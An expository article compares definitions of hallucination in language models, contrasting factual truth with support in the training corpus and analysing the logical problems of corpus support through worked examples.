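# Defining Hallucination in Language Models: Support in the Training Text or Factual Truth

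## How language models make statements, and how "hallucination" came to have several meanings

A language model is a computer program that generates text. People use chat systems built on language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to ask about law, illness, history and other people. Some of the answers are well written but contain invented or incorrect details, such as a book that nobody wrote or a date that is off by a decade. This is usually called hallucination. Researchers agree that it is a fault but disagree about how to define it. One definition, the factual standard, counts a claim as hallucinated if it is false. Another, the corpus standard, counts a claim as hallucinated if the text the model learned from does not support it, whether or not the claim is true.

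The word "hallucination" was first used to criticise programs that translate or summarise a document, whose output could be compared only with that document. At that time it meant neither a lack of support in the training text nor factual error. Much of the present confusion comes from applying the word to programs that answer questions without a source document.

### From probabilities to statements

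Mathematically, a language model is a probability distribution over text. The program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Let $x$ be the input and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ a response of $T$ tokens. The probability of the whole response is then a product of one factor per token, as Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, set out:

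$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the input and the part of the response already written. It depends on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To produce an answer, the program uses the probabilities of the possible next tokens to pick one, appends it to the text and repeats. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability should fall on "Paris". After a question about the runner-up in an obscure local chess tournament, the probabilities still add up to one, so the program will still produce some continuation, which may be "I don't know" (an abstention) or a name.

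The parameters come from training. In the first stage, pre-training, the program predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the token that came next in the text more probable. A model at this stage mostly continues text, so developers add post-training, which *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divides into two steps. Developers first fine-tune the model on pairs of instructions and good responses. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they train a second model to predict which of two responses people prefer, and train the language model to score well with it. Post-training can make a model abstain more often, and it can also add facts. The training corpus is all the text used in these stages.

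When someone uses a language model, it receives a prompt containing the user's question, any instructions and any accompanying text. Many systems also use retrieval, in which a search program looks for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. A reader can check the answer against these documents because the prompt contains their full text. The training corpus is harder to check against, since it affects the answer only through the model's parameters and few people outside the developer can search it.

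Longer answers tend to mix right and wrong, so evaluators break them into claims. A claim is the smallest part of an output that can be judged true or false by itself. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) find two claims in the answer that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for novels about alienation and surrealism. The claim that he won is false, since Jon Fosse did, but the claim that he writes such novels is true. Splitting an answer into claims involves choices. Liu and colleagues warn against treating "X is true" and "X is likely true" as the same claim, and they would mark a claim that nobody can evaluate as unknown, not as hallucinated.

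Researchers judge a model's claim by checking it against a reference, which can be the prompt, the training corpus or the facts. The prompt is the natural reference when a user has supplied a document and wants an answer that keeps to it. Checking against the training corpus separates what the model learned from what it made up. Someone who plans to act on the answer cares whether it matches the facts.

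### Translation and summaries

Engineers first used the word "hallucination" approvingly. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces it to computer vision, where it described methods that sharpen a blurred picture or fill in a missing part by adding plausible detail. The negative sense came with machine translation. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) showed that neural translation systems could return sentences "completely untethered from the source material", and called these hallucinations. In translation, the source sentence was the obvious reference for judging the output.

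Summaries complicated the matter, because a summary can say something its document does not support and still be correct. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts a summary as hallucinated if it contains any span of words that the document does not support, leaving aside paraphrase and anything a reader could infer. The paper distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which misuse material from the document, from extrinsic ones, which add material that the document does not contain. In an intrinsic example, a system called the mayoral candidate Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". Another news article discussed in the paper reports that Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for mayor of London, without giving the year of the election. A model's summary and the journalist's own both added "2016", which is correct but still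 an extrinsic hallucination under this definition.

Such a definition can be far from ordinary ideas of error, as the study's figures show. Maynez and colleagues sampled 500 BBC articles and gave annotators five one-sentence summaries of each, four from different systems and one by the journalist. Three annotators marked each summary. All three agreed on at least one hallucinated word in 73.1 to 79.3 percent of the summaries from each system, and in 76.9 percent of the journalists' summaries. The journalists had written their sentences as introductions to the articles and often included true information that the articles themselves left out.

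In a second round, annotators checked the systems' hallucinated summaries against outside sources such as Wikipedia. The researchers left out the journalists' sentences, which they presumed factual. More than 90 percent of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. Of the best system's summaries, 26.9 percent were faithful to the article, and 34.7 percent were either faithful or true. If the faithful summaries are assumed to be true, judging summaries against the facts instead of the article would lower that system's hallucination rate from 73.1 to 65.3 percent. The journalists' rate would presumably fall from 76.9 percent to nearly zero. Maynez and colleagues favoured tolerating true additions but reported that the field had no consensus on the point.

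The survey by Ji and colleagues defined hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", which became the field's standard wording. It also slightly changed the definitions of the two subtypes. An intrinsic hallucination now meant output that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one meant output that the source neither supports nor contradicts. If an article gives 2019 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved, a summary that gives 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If a summary of an article on COVID-19 vaccines adds that China has begun clinical trials, and the article does not mention China, the hallucination is extrinsic.

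### Questions without a document

This wording works when the model is given a source. Maynez and colleagues had already noted that open-ended generation, such as continuing a story, "requires the model to hallucinate text", because everything new in it goes beyond the input. Likewise, if the prompt is the only reference, every informative answer to "Who discovered penicillin?" is an extrinsic hallucination, even the correct one. Applying the definition to such questions therefore required a source other than the prompt.

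Ji and colleagues already let the source vary with the task: the article in summarisation, a table in programs that turn data into prose, and world knowledge in question answering. Yet elsewhere in the same survey, they say that a model hallucinates when it recites a private phone number from its training corpus, because the number is not in the input. By the corpus standard, the model is not hallucinating, because the number appears in the corpus.

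OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. A closed-domain hallucination occurs when the user tells the model to use only a given text and the model adds something that is not in it. An open-domain hallucination occurs when the model confidently gives false information about the world, with no particular input text involved. OpenAI checked for open-domain hallucinations by comparing the model's answers with a set it had reviewed for factual accuracy. Two other papers from the same year kept the distinction but used the training data as the standard for open-domain hallucination. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes open-domain hallucinations as lacking factual grounding in that data. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023) defines hallucination as fabricated text without such grounding, which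 excludes errors the model learned from its training data, such as the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains. "Open-domain hallucination" could therefore mean either a false statement or one without grounding in the training data. Readers can safely assume only that the evaluator judges the answer without a text supplied with the request.

Later work made the split explicit. Huang and colleagues argued that language models' errors are mostly factual, and replaced the old pair of terms with "factuality hallucination", a departure from verifiable real-world facts, and "faithfulness hallucination", a departure from the user's input or from the rest of the output. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argued instead that the vagueness of "source" had led researchers to count factual errors as hallucinations. They proposed that the source for an open question should be the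 training data, which can be defined without first settling what is true. Ziwei Ji, the second author of this paper, was also the first author of the 2022 survey, so the two definitions do not come from entirely separate groups of researchers.

Liu and colleagues give an example of an answer that two researchers might judge differently. The prompt contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A researcher who works on summarisation might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text, while one who works on open questions might not, because it is true. The corpus standard hardly helps to settle the dispute, because a large training corpus will contain both Conan Doyle's stories and many statements that Holmes never existed, so it supports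 both the model's reply and the reply "221B Baker Street". Liu and colleagues conclude that evaluators should state which references they use and which one takes priority when they conflict.

### The changing sense of "extrinsic"

Researchers still use the older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but with new meanings. Bang and colleagues defined "extrinsic" in relation to the training data, and Agnimo and colleagues follow them. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, use the pair differently, with "intrinsic" meaning internal inconsistency.

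| Work | Intrinsic hallucination | Extrinsic hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Misuses material from the document | Adds material absent from the document |
| Ji and colleagues | Contradicts the source | The source neither supports nor contradicts it |
| Huang and colleagues, on earlier usage | Conflicts with the source | Neither the source nor outside knowledge bases can verify it |
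| Bang and colleagues | Is inconsistent with the input | Is inconsistent with the training data |
| Müller and colleagues | Is internally inconsistent | Brings in unsupported external facts |

Maynez and colleagues classify the correct "2016" in the summary about Zac Goldsmith as an extrinsic hallucination. Bang and colleagues would classify it as intrinsic, because they count any content that the input does not support as intrinsic. They would not call it extrinsic if the training data gave the date of the election. A rate of "extrinsic hallucination" from 2020 and one from 2025 may therefore have no cases in common. Agnimo and colleagues make a similar complaint about test sets, where a comparison of scores "partly compares definitions rather than methods".

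### How researchers use the word now

Müller and colleagues summarise two attempts from 2024 to count the meanings of "hallucination". Maleki and colleagues searched fourteen bibliographic databases and found no consistent usage. Venkit and colleagues audited 103 publications, surveyed 171 practitioners and also found that definitions vary.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent count of how papers define hallucination. It covers the 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences (ICML, NeurIPS, ICLR, ACL and EMNLP) between 2021 and 2025, and assigns each paper one definition. In 36 papers (40 percent), any factually incorrect output counted as a hallucination. Another 32 (35 percent) counted only confident factual errors. In 19 (21 percent), the word meant output unfaithful to a supplied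 text, and in the remaining 4 (4 percent) it meant output that contradicts itself. About three quarters of the papers therefore define hallucination as some kind of factual error, and unfaithfulness to a supplied text, the sense the word had in translation and summarisation, has become a minority usage.

Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 researchers who had first-authored papers on hallucination, and collected their answers before showing them any hypothesis. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so. When asked which dimensions matter most for classifying hallucinations, 19 chose whether the model lacks the relevant knowledge or misapplies knowledge it has. That distinction concerns the cause of an error and doesn't settle what counts as an error.

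The survey is small, and the audit covers less of the literature than its percentages suggest, because its filter on titles misses papers that treat the same problem under names such as factuality or faithfulness. Kim and colleagues also defend their own definition, on which only confident errors are hallucinations, and they built their classification around it. The classification separates confident errors from the rest with some care, but it has no class for the corpus standard. The audit puts *HalluLens* under "any factual error", although Bang and colleagues wrote it to distinguish hallucination from factual error.

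## Training text as the standard of correctness

Under the corpus standard, a claim is a hallucination if the training corpus doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. A false claim that the corpus supports is not a hallucination. People who hold this standard accept both results and use "factuality" to mean whether the output is true, which they treat as a separate question.

### Three wordings

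*Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, a 2023 paper on invented book and article titles, defines hallucination as "fabricated text that has little or no grounding in the training data". A falsehood counts as grounded only if the training data mentions it and treats it as true.

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to law in *Large Legal Fictions*, which tested language models on American case law. Mirac Suzgun, one of the researchers, had also worked on the 2023 paper. They distinguish three kinds of hallucination. A response can conflict with the prompt, conflict with the facts, or be one that "either contradicts or does not directly derive from its training corpus". For the third kind, they write that output should in general be "logically derivable from the content of its training corpus", whether or not that content is true.

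Bang and colleagues count output as a hallucination only if it is inconsistent with the training corpus or the input. If an answer matches the corpus but is wrong, for instance because the world has changed since training, they call it a failure of factuality, not a hallucination.

The three wordings differ in strictness. "Little or no grounding" allows for degrees. "Logically derivable" suggests something close to proof, though how strictly to read it is unclear. "Consistent with" sounds weakest, since a corpus that never mentions a subject is consistent with any claim about it. One of Bang and colleagues' examples shows that they cannot mean it this loosely.

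### Voldemort and the bookstore

Dahl and colleagues illustrate what their definition implies with two language models, one trained only on the Harry Potter series and the other only on *Pride and Prejudice*. Both models answer "Tom Marvolo Riddle" when asked for the real name of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. The first model's answer is to be expected because the novels give the name, but the second model's is a hallucination because nothing in Austen's novel is a basis for any claim about Voldemort. Under the factual standard, both answers would be correct, provided the evaluator accepts the Harry Potter novels as the authority on their own characters.

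Conversely, the model that learned only from Harry Potter might say that a train to a school of magic leaves from King's Cross station in London. That is false, but the corpus supports it, and nothing in the corpus marks the story as fiction.

No real model resembles the one that knows only Austen, and even that model would give the right answer a minute probability, because the word "Marvolo" does not occur in *Pride and Prejudice*. In practice, true but unsupported answers are more like lucky guesses, as when a model with no information about a politician's birthday happens to produce the right date. They seem to be uncommon, at least for titles. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* reports that titles which exist but are missing from the training data were "quite rare". *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, describes a related case, "procedural hallucination",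 in which every statement in a response is correct but the model reached them by flawed reasoning or without a proper basis in its training data. The survey counts this as a fault because such output is unpredictable even when it is right.

Bang and colleagues had language models invent business names, then used a web search to check that no such businesses existed. Their example is Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookstore in Hong Kong. When a user asks about Storyhouse, a model replies that the shop is known for its unique collections of novels. Bang and colleagues call this reply a hallucination because a nonexistent shop is absent from the training data, and the model should have detected that it had no information about it.

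Nothing in the corpus contradicts the existence of Storyhouse, so the answer is consistent with the corpus in the ordinary logical sense. It counts as a hallucination only if lack of support is enough to make it one, so "not consistent with the training data" has to include "not supported by the training data". The answer is also false, so the example does not favour the corpus standard over the factual one. The example where the two standards give different results is Voldemort's name.

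### A reference that does not change

Every test for hallucination needs what researchers call an oracle, a source used to decide whether an output passes. The main argument for the corpus standard is that it has a better oracle. An oracle for truth lies outside the model, and Bang and colleagues point out that it can be hard to define and sometimes controversial. It also has to be kept up to date. A training corpus is complete when training ends and contains the knowledge the model had access to, so it seems fair to judge the model against it, and the oracle can be "defined internally with respect to the model". Agnimo and colleagues credit a 2024 article by Isabelle Augenstein and others with the underlying idea that a response should match the evidence the model was supposed to use.

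However, the corpus is fixed only for one version of one model. Two models usually have different corpora, so their hallucination rates are measured against different references, as with the two models asked about Voldemort. The reference also changes when a developer trains a new version on newer text.

A more practical objection is that almost nobody outside the developer can inspect the training corpus. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment of the companies that build large models, lists training data among the subjects about which they disclose least. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, broadly accept Bang and colleagues' definition but find "inconsistent with training data" difficult to apply in practice. Even the 2023 paper on invented titles concedes that its authors could not say what was truly grounded without access to the data.

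Researchers have replied in three ways. One is to use a stand-in for the corpus. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia, on the assumption that most advanced models learn from it. The 2023 paper uses web search. The researchers asked each of six models for 1,000 titles of works in computer science and labelled a title as hallucinated if a Bing search for the exact phrase returned nothing. They reasoned that the web contains nearly every article title in the training data, and that titles are too specific to turn up by chance. Four computer scientists labelled 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each one's labels matched the Bing labels for at least 99.

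That agreement shows that Bing finds real works. It doesn't show whether those works were in the training corpus, because the four labellers were also searching the web to see whether each work existed. An evaluator using the factual standard would check the same thing, so when Bing results stand in for the training corpus, the two standards give every title the same label. Much the same happens when Wikipedia is the stand-in, for facts that are settled and have not changed.

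Fan and colleagues also point out that a model answering at length may draw on sources other than Wikipedia, so an answer that contradicts a Wikipedia article may still agree with something else in the corpus. Agnimo and colleagues soften the definition to allow for this, asking whether a response has support in knowledge the model is "expected to have encountered" during pre-training. This makes the standard usable, but the reference is no longer internal to the model, because it is now an evaluator's estimate of what the corpus should contain. That estimate also needs evidence. Agnimo and colleagues note that, for popular question sets such as TriviaQA, nobody has generally established that the training data can answer all the questions.

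Another reply is that some corpora are open. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool for OLMo, a family of models with public training data. The tool searches all of that data, trillions of tokens, and within seconds shows every long enough passage of a model's response that appears there word for word, along with the source documents. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) counts how often short runs of words occur in RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens. This work shows that the corpus standard is testable in principle, and a developer of a closed model could run the same kind of search on its own data. But word-for-word matching misses paraphrases, and a match can come from a document that quotes a claim in order to deny it.

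Fan and colleagues take a third approach, requiring the model to cite sources for its factual claims. If an evaluator can find the source and verify the passage, they take this as evidence that the model is drawing on that document. If nobody can find the source, they count the reference as hallucinated. Outsiders can carry out this check, but it doesn't establish whether a claim was in the corpus. A page on the web may not have been in the corpus, and a model may have learned a claim from the corpus without being able to name the document. Their formal definition requires support from the supplied documents or from "in-parameter" knowledge, meaning what the model retained from training. This also differs from the corpus standard, because a model does not retain everything in its corpus.

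### Disputed facts

The corpus standard is also meant to spare evaluators from deciding contested questions. Under the factual standard, an evaluator has to mark answers right or wrong even where experts have not settled the question. Bang and colleagues found such cases in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its answer key includes the claim that there is no strong scientific evidence that kindergarten is crucial for children's development, and they cite research against it. Under the corpus standard, the evaluator only has to check whether the training data support the answer. Bang and colleagues therefore do not count a controversial statement as a hallucination if the data contain some evidence for it.

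Bang and colleagues write that content is not hallucinated if it is "supported by any part of the training data". Under this rule, a claim on any side of a dispute passes if the corpus supports it, even if the claim is wrong. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, give the example of a corpus that contains accurate news articles saying that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites saying that he was born in Kenya. Bang and colleagues would call "Kenya" a factual error rather than a hallucination, so a reader who sees only a hallucination rate would miss it. The rule also becomes more lenient as corpora grow, because new documents can add support for claims but never remove it.

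A stricter version of the rule could require support from most of the corpus, or from its reliable parts. The second option requires someone to decide which parts are reliable, the kind of judgment the corpus standard was meant to avoid.

Evaluators who use the factual standard can also avoid disputes by naming an authority in advance. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that truth "can be pluralistic" and choose one source for each task, such as the official index of Python packages for questions about software. Liu and colleagues recommend a bounded source with a version number, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines, and describe the result as consistency with that source, not as absolute truth. A dated snapshot is as fixed as a training corpus, anyone can read it, and evaluators can use the same one for every model. This considerably weakens the case for using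 the corpus as an oracle, leaving the claim that the corpus is the right reference because the model learned from it.

### The model's fault and the data's fault

That claim is strongest as an argument about blame. A model that repeats a myth from its corpus has learned the corpus correctly, and the error lies in the data. If a false claim does not appear in the corpus at all, the error must have arisen while the model was learning or generating the answer. Anyone trying to repair the system needs to know which kind of error occurred, and calling both "hallucination" hides the difference.

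Ravichander and colleagues have tested how much the difference matters. They collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models and picked out the false claims. They then searched training corpora for the origin of some of them, and sorted the errors into three types:

- Type A: the correct fact was in the corpus, but the model still got it wrong.
- Type B: the corpus contained the false claim, or contained something that was true only in its original context.
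- Type C: the corpus contained neither the correct fact nor the false one.

The results varied widely by subject. When models gave the wrong university for a US senator, the correct one was commonly in the corpus (type A). When models described meetings between historical figures whose lifetimes did not overlap, the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so there was little sign that the corpus had suggested the meeting. Models also often told users to import Python packages that are not in the official index, and many of these names did occur in training text. The researchers found 28 of OLMo's 73 invented names (38 percent) and 21 of 29 (72 percent) for Llama-3-70B, a model from Meta. Only OLMo's corpus was public, so for the other models they searched large web collections that seemed likely to resemble the training data.

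These figures also weaken the Storyhouse example's assumption that what does not exist cannot be in the corpus. Some of the package names came from files in someone's own project, and others were withdrawn packages or functions inside a different package. It is debatable whether such documents support the claim that a public package exists, so the share of package errors that count as supported under the corpus standard may be well below 72 percent.

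Strictly applied, the corpus standard would count type A and type C errors as hallucinations, but not type B errors where the corpus makes the false claim. Ravichander and colleagues count all three. They define hallucination by established knowledge and the supplied context, and use the corpus only to explain where the errors come from. This lets them separate the model's fault from the data's without building that distinction into the definition. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) similarly distinguishes falsehoods that a model persistently repeats, because of myths or outdated information in its data, from plausible-sounding inventions that are essentially random, but calls both factual hallucinations. The argument from blame is thus a good reason to record whether the corpus supports an error, but a weaker reason to stop calling supported errors hallucinations.

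### A model trained on lies

If a developer trains a model on fabricated medical studies and the model repeats them faithfully, its hallucination rate is zero by the corpus standard. This follows from Dahl and colleagues' definition, which does not require the corpus to be true.

Defenders reply that the model would pass one test and fail another. Bang and colleagues want separate benchmarks for hallucination and factuality. Fan and colleagues likewise list stale or skewed training data as a different failure from hallucination, to be evaluated separately. This is a fair answer as long as somebody reports both results. It is less convincing if a company advertises only the lower number, especially since the company chose the training data and customers receive the model and its data as one product.

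Under this standard, errors that models created could also stop counting as hallucinations. If people post a model's false answers online and the next training corpus includes those pages, the same answers would then count as supported, and the measured hallucination rate would fall even though no answer had improved.

A related objection is that users care whether an answer is true, not what the training corpus contained. Dahl and colleagues largely agree. They define hallucination relative to the corpus but test only whether answers conflict with the facts, because a lawyer cannot tolerate a misstatement of binding law. They add that departing from the corpus can even be welcome, as when a model proposes a new legal analogy, and that deciding how much departure is too much is a value judgement.

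Some users do care about the corpus. Dahl and colleagues mention law firms that train a model further on their own research memos and style guides. Such a firm chooses the text because it wants the output to reflect it, so it would consider a response without support in that text a failure. This is probably the best argument that users, and not only developers, would want the corpus standard. The argument depends on the user having selected the corpus and being able to read it, which is not true of someone using a public chat system.

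### Two faults and their remedies

Finally, defenders argue that errors with support in the training text need different fixes from errors without it, and so should be measured differently. The 2023 paper suggests that developers could reduce grounded errors by curating a training set with fewer mistakes, or by training with human feedback. It is less clear that better data would fix ungrounded errors, and the paper suggests that part of the answer may lie in how a model generates text. Bang and colleagues recommend that models abstain to reduce hallucination and draw on additional knowledge, for example through retrieval, to improve factuality. A model that abstains when uncertain avoids inventing Storyhouse but learns nothing new about bookstores.

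The remedies overlap, which weakens this argument. Retrieval can correct a myth learned in training or supply a fact that the corpus lacked, and abstention can stop a model from repeating a falsehood that the corpus supports. The corpus standard also groups together errors with different causes. A model that names the wrong university for a senator, when the right one was in its corpus, failed to learn or recall the fact, whereas a model asked about something its corpus never covered has nothing to recall. Ravichander and colleagues expect that effective mitigation will need several complementary methods. They suggest retrieval for rare facts and expressions of uncertainty when the retrieved documents also lack the answer. A developer choosing between these methods would learn more from the three types of error than from a single rate on either standard.

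### Use since 2025

The corpus standard has spread mainly through the test questions that Bang and colleagues published. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses them to study methods for detecting hallucinations, and treats a wrong answer to a question drawn from Wikipedia as "unsupported by the training corpus". Agnimo and colleagues use the same questions with their softened definition. Both groups state the corpus standard but check answers against Wikipedia or a list of invented names, without consulting the corpus of the model they are testing.

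Other recent papers still use truth as the reference or leave the choice open. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) groups extrinsic hallucinations with factual ones, as conflicts with "external knowledge or real-world truth". Bang and colleagues had argued against merging the two a few months earlier. Liu and colleagues ask only that evaluators state their reference, and they treat the training data as one of many possible references.

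## What it means for a claim to follow from the training text

An evaluator who could search a model's whole training corpus would still need a rule for deciding which claims the corpus supports. The corpus might state a claim, logically imply it, make it likely, or merely not contradict it. Researchers who judge hallucination against the training corpus rarely say which of these relations they mean, and the terms they use ("grounded", "derivable", "consistent") suggest different ones.

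A corpus of three one-sentence documents is enough to show the difference:

- Ana was born in Lima.
- Lima is in Peru.
- Ana was born in Quito.

A model trained on these documents might generate the claim that Ana was born in Lima, in Peru, in Quito or in May, or that she speaks Spanish. It is easier to leave out the document about Quito at first, because it contradicts the one about Lima.

### Stated, entailed, probable and consistent

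Let $\Gamma$ be the set of sentences asserted in the corpus, limited for now to those about Lima and Peru, and let $\varphi$ be the claim under test.

The corpus *states* $\varphi$ if some sentence in $\Gamma$ expresses it, in the same words or in a paraphrase. Here the corpus states that Ana was born in Lima, so it also states that Lima is Ana's birthplace.

The corpus *entails* $\varphi$, written $\Gamma \models \varphi$, if $\varphi$ is true in every possible situation in which all the sentences of $\Gamma$ are true. Neither document states that Ana was born in Peru, but the two together entail it, given the rule that anyone born in a city is born in the country that contains it. Writers seldom spell out such rules, so the evaluator has to supply them. But if evaluators add everything they know about the world to $\Gamma$, the enlarged set entails every fact they know, including facts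 the corpus never mentions, and the corpus standard turns into the factual standard. Evaluators therefore have to add only the meanings of words and rules that no reader would question.

In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, Kees van Deemter (2024) uses logical consequence to classify the errors of programs that turn data into prose. A text contains a hallucination if the data do not entail it, and it leaves something out if it does not entail the data. This test suits a small table, which usually has no contradictions and contains only what its compiler asserts. It is harder to apply to a training corpus, which contains contradictions and statements that its compilers do not assert.

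The corpus makes $\varphi$ *probable* if $P(\varphi \mid \Gamma) \ge t$, where $t$ is a threshold the evaluator picks. Most people born in Lima speak Spanish, so the claim that Ana does would pass at any reasonable threshold. The corpus does not entail this claim, because she might have left Peru as a baby. The claim that she was born in May has probability of about 31/365, or 0.085.

Finally, $\varphi$ is *consistent* with the corpus if the corpus does not entail its negation: $\Gamma \not\models \neg\varphi$.

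| Claim about Ana | Stated | Entailed | Probable | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Lima | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Born in Peru | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speaks Spanish | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Born in May | No | No | No | Yes |
| Born in Quito | No | No | No | No |

If $\Gamma$ contains no contradiction, every claim it entails is also consistent with it, because some possible situation makes all of $\Gamma$ true, and the entailed claim is true in that situation too. But many claims are consistent with $\Gamma$ without being entailed by it. The two documents are consistent with Ana having been born in any month, so a model could name any month and pass a consistency test. Such a test catches only errors on matters that the corpus settles, and people often complain that a model has invented something when the corpus doesn't settle the matter.

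A probability threshold for support can give contradictory results when claims are combined. Suppose the threshold is 0.9. The claim that Ana was not born in January has a probability of about 0.915, so it passes, as do the matching claims for the other eleven months. An evaluator who judges claims one at a time would accept all twelve, even though together they rule out every month of the year. Raising the threshold to 0.99 doesn't help, because the claim that she was not born on a particular day would still pass for every day of the year. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox.

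### Documents that contradict each other

Now add the document about Quito. Nobody is born in two cities, so no possible situation makes all three documents true. By the definition above, the corpus then entails every claim whatsoever, because there is no situation in which $\Gamma$ is true and the claim false. The same result can be reached in steps:

1. Ana was born in Lima, according to one document.
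2. Therefore Ana was born in Lima or she was born in May, since an "or" sentence is true if either half is.
3. Ana was not born in Lima, because another document gives Quito.
4. Therefore Ana was born in May.

The same steps prove that she was not born in May, or that Lima is in Norway. Taken literally, then, a definition that counts a claim as a hallucination only when it can't be derived from the corpus would count none of a model's claims as hallucinations if its corpus were contradictory. A definition based on consistency would count all of them, because a contradictory corpus entails the negation of every claim. Conditional probability would be undefined, because the formula divides by the probability of $\Gamma$, which is zero.

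Every large corpus contains contradictions. Some arise because facts change over time. A page from 2022 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics and a page from late 2024 names Paris, and adding the dates reconciles them. Dates do not resolve contradictions about Ana's birthplace or about Barack Obama's, on which news articles and conspiracy websites disagree.

Bang and colleagues count a claim as supported if any part of the training data supports it. This rule avoids the collapse if a "part" is a single document, since the Lima and Quito claims both pass and the May claim does not. But the Peru claim also fails, because it takes two documents to show that Ana was born there. If a part can be any group of documents, the Peru claim passes, but so does every other claim, because one such group contains both the Lima and Quito claims, and anything follows from a contradiction.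 Bang and colleagues do not say how large a part may be. They do note that contradictory data can lead a model to produce output that matches no part of the data. "Ana was born in Lima, Ecuador" would be an example.

Logicians make a more exact repair by using only consistent groups of documents, those that contain no contradictions. A permissive version counts a claim as supported if at least one consistent group entails it. The claims about Lima, Peru and Quito then pass and the one about May fails, which is probably close to what Bang and colleagues intend. But an answer that says in one paragraph that Ana was born in Lima and in the next that she was born in Quito would still pass if each claim were checked separately, even though no consistent group supports the whole answer.

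Under a cautious version, a claim follows only if it is entailed by every consistent group of sentences that cannot be enlarged without contradiction. For Ana there are two such groups, one with Lima and one with Quito, and each also contains the sentence that Lima is in Peru. Both entail that she was born in Lima or Quito, but neither city follows on its own. This is reasonable when the documents are evenly matched, but the result would be the same if a thousand documents gave Lima and one gave Quito. The rule is also impossible to apply directly at scale, because a corpus with only a hundred separate contradictions of this kind has $2^{100}$ such groups, more than $10^{30}$.

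Counting documents works when a single document contradicts the rest. It doesn't settle Ana's case, where the documents are evenly split, and in a real corpus one mistaken news story may be counted hundreds of times because hundreds of sites copied it. Two claims can also each have majority support when their combination does not. Suppose that one document describes Ana as a Peruvian poet, another as a Peruvian surgeon and another as a Chilean poet. Two of the three describe her as Peruvian and two describe her as a poet, but only one describes her as a Peruvian poet.

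Weighting documents by reliability would let a birth register outweigh a fan page. An evaluator could try to estimate reliability from the corpus, without outside judgment, by trusting sources that usually agree with others. However, sites that copy from one another would then look reliable.

The right repair depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to know whether a false claim could have come from the data should use the permissive rule, since a single bad document might be responsible. For someone who wants to rely on the answer, that rule accepts far too many claims, and some weighting is unavoidable. Liu and colleagues advise stating which source takes priority, and their advice applies as much within a corpus as between references.

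The claim that Ana speaks Spanish is the least affected by the conflict, even though no consistent group of documents entails it. It is probable whether she was born in Lima or in Quito, so an evaluator who accepts probable claims can accept it without finding out which document is wrong.

### Sentences that nobody asserts

So far, every sentence in the corpus has been one its writer meant as true. But novelists describe events that never happened, and journalists quote politicians to refute them, so the evaluator has to decide whether anyone meant a sentence as true.

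Formal mathematics separates stating a claim from asserting that it is true. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and Mathlib is its main shared library. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that included a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. Nobody had a proof at the time. Mathlib states the hypothesis as a definition, which specifies what it means without asserting that it is true. Asserting it would require a theorem with a proof that the computer accepts. Any model trained on Mathlib's code since then has had the full statement in its training text without any support for it.

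Ordinary prose has no such marking, but an evaluator can imitate it by recording who wrote what. Instead of "Ana was born in Quito", $\Gamma$ would contain "The writer of this document states that Ana was born in Quito". Quotation and fiction then cause no trouble, and contradictory documents no longer make $\Gamma$ inconsistent, because two writers can disagree. But nothing about Ana now follows from $\Gamma$. To conclude that she was born in Quito, the evaluator has to add that the writer was sincere and well informed on this point. The evaluator therefore has to judge the reliability of every document, not just the contradictory ones.

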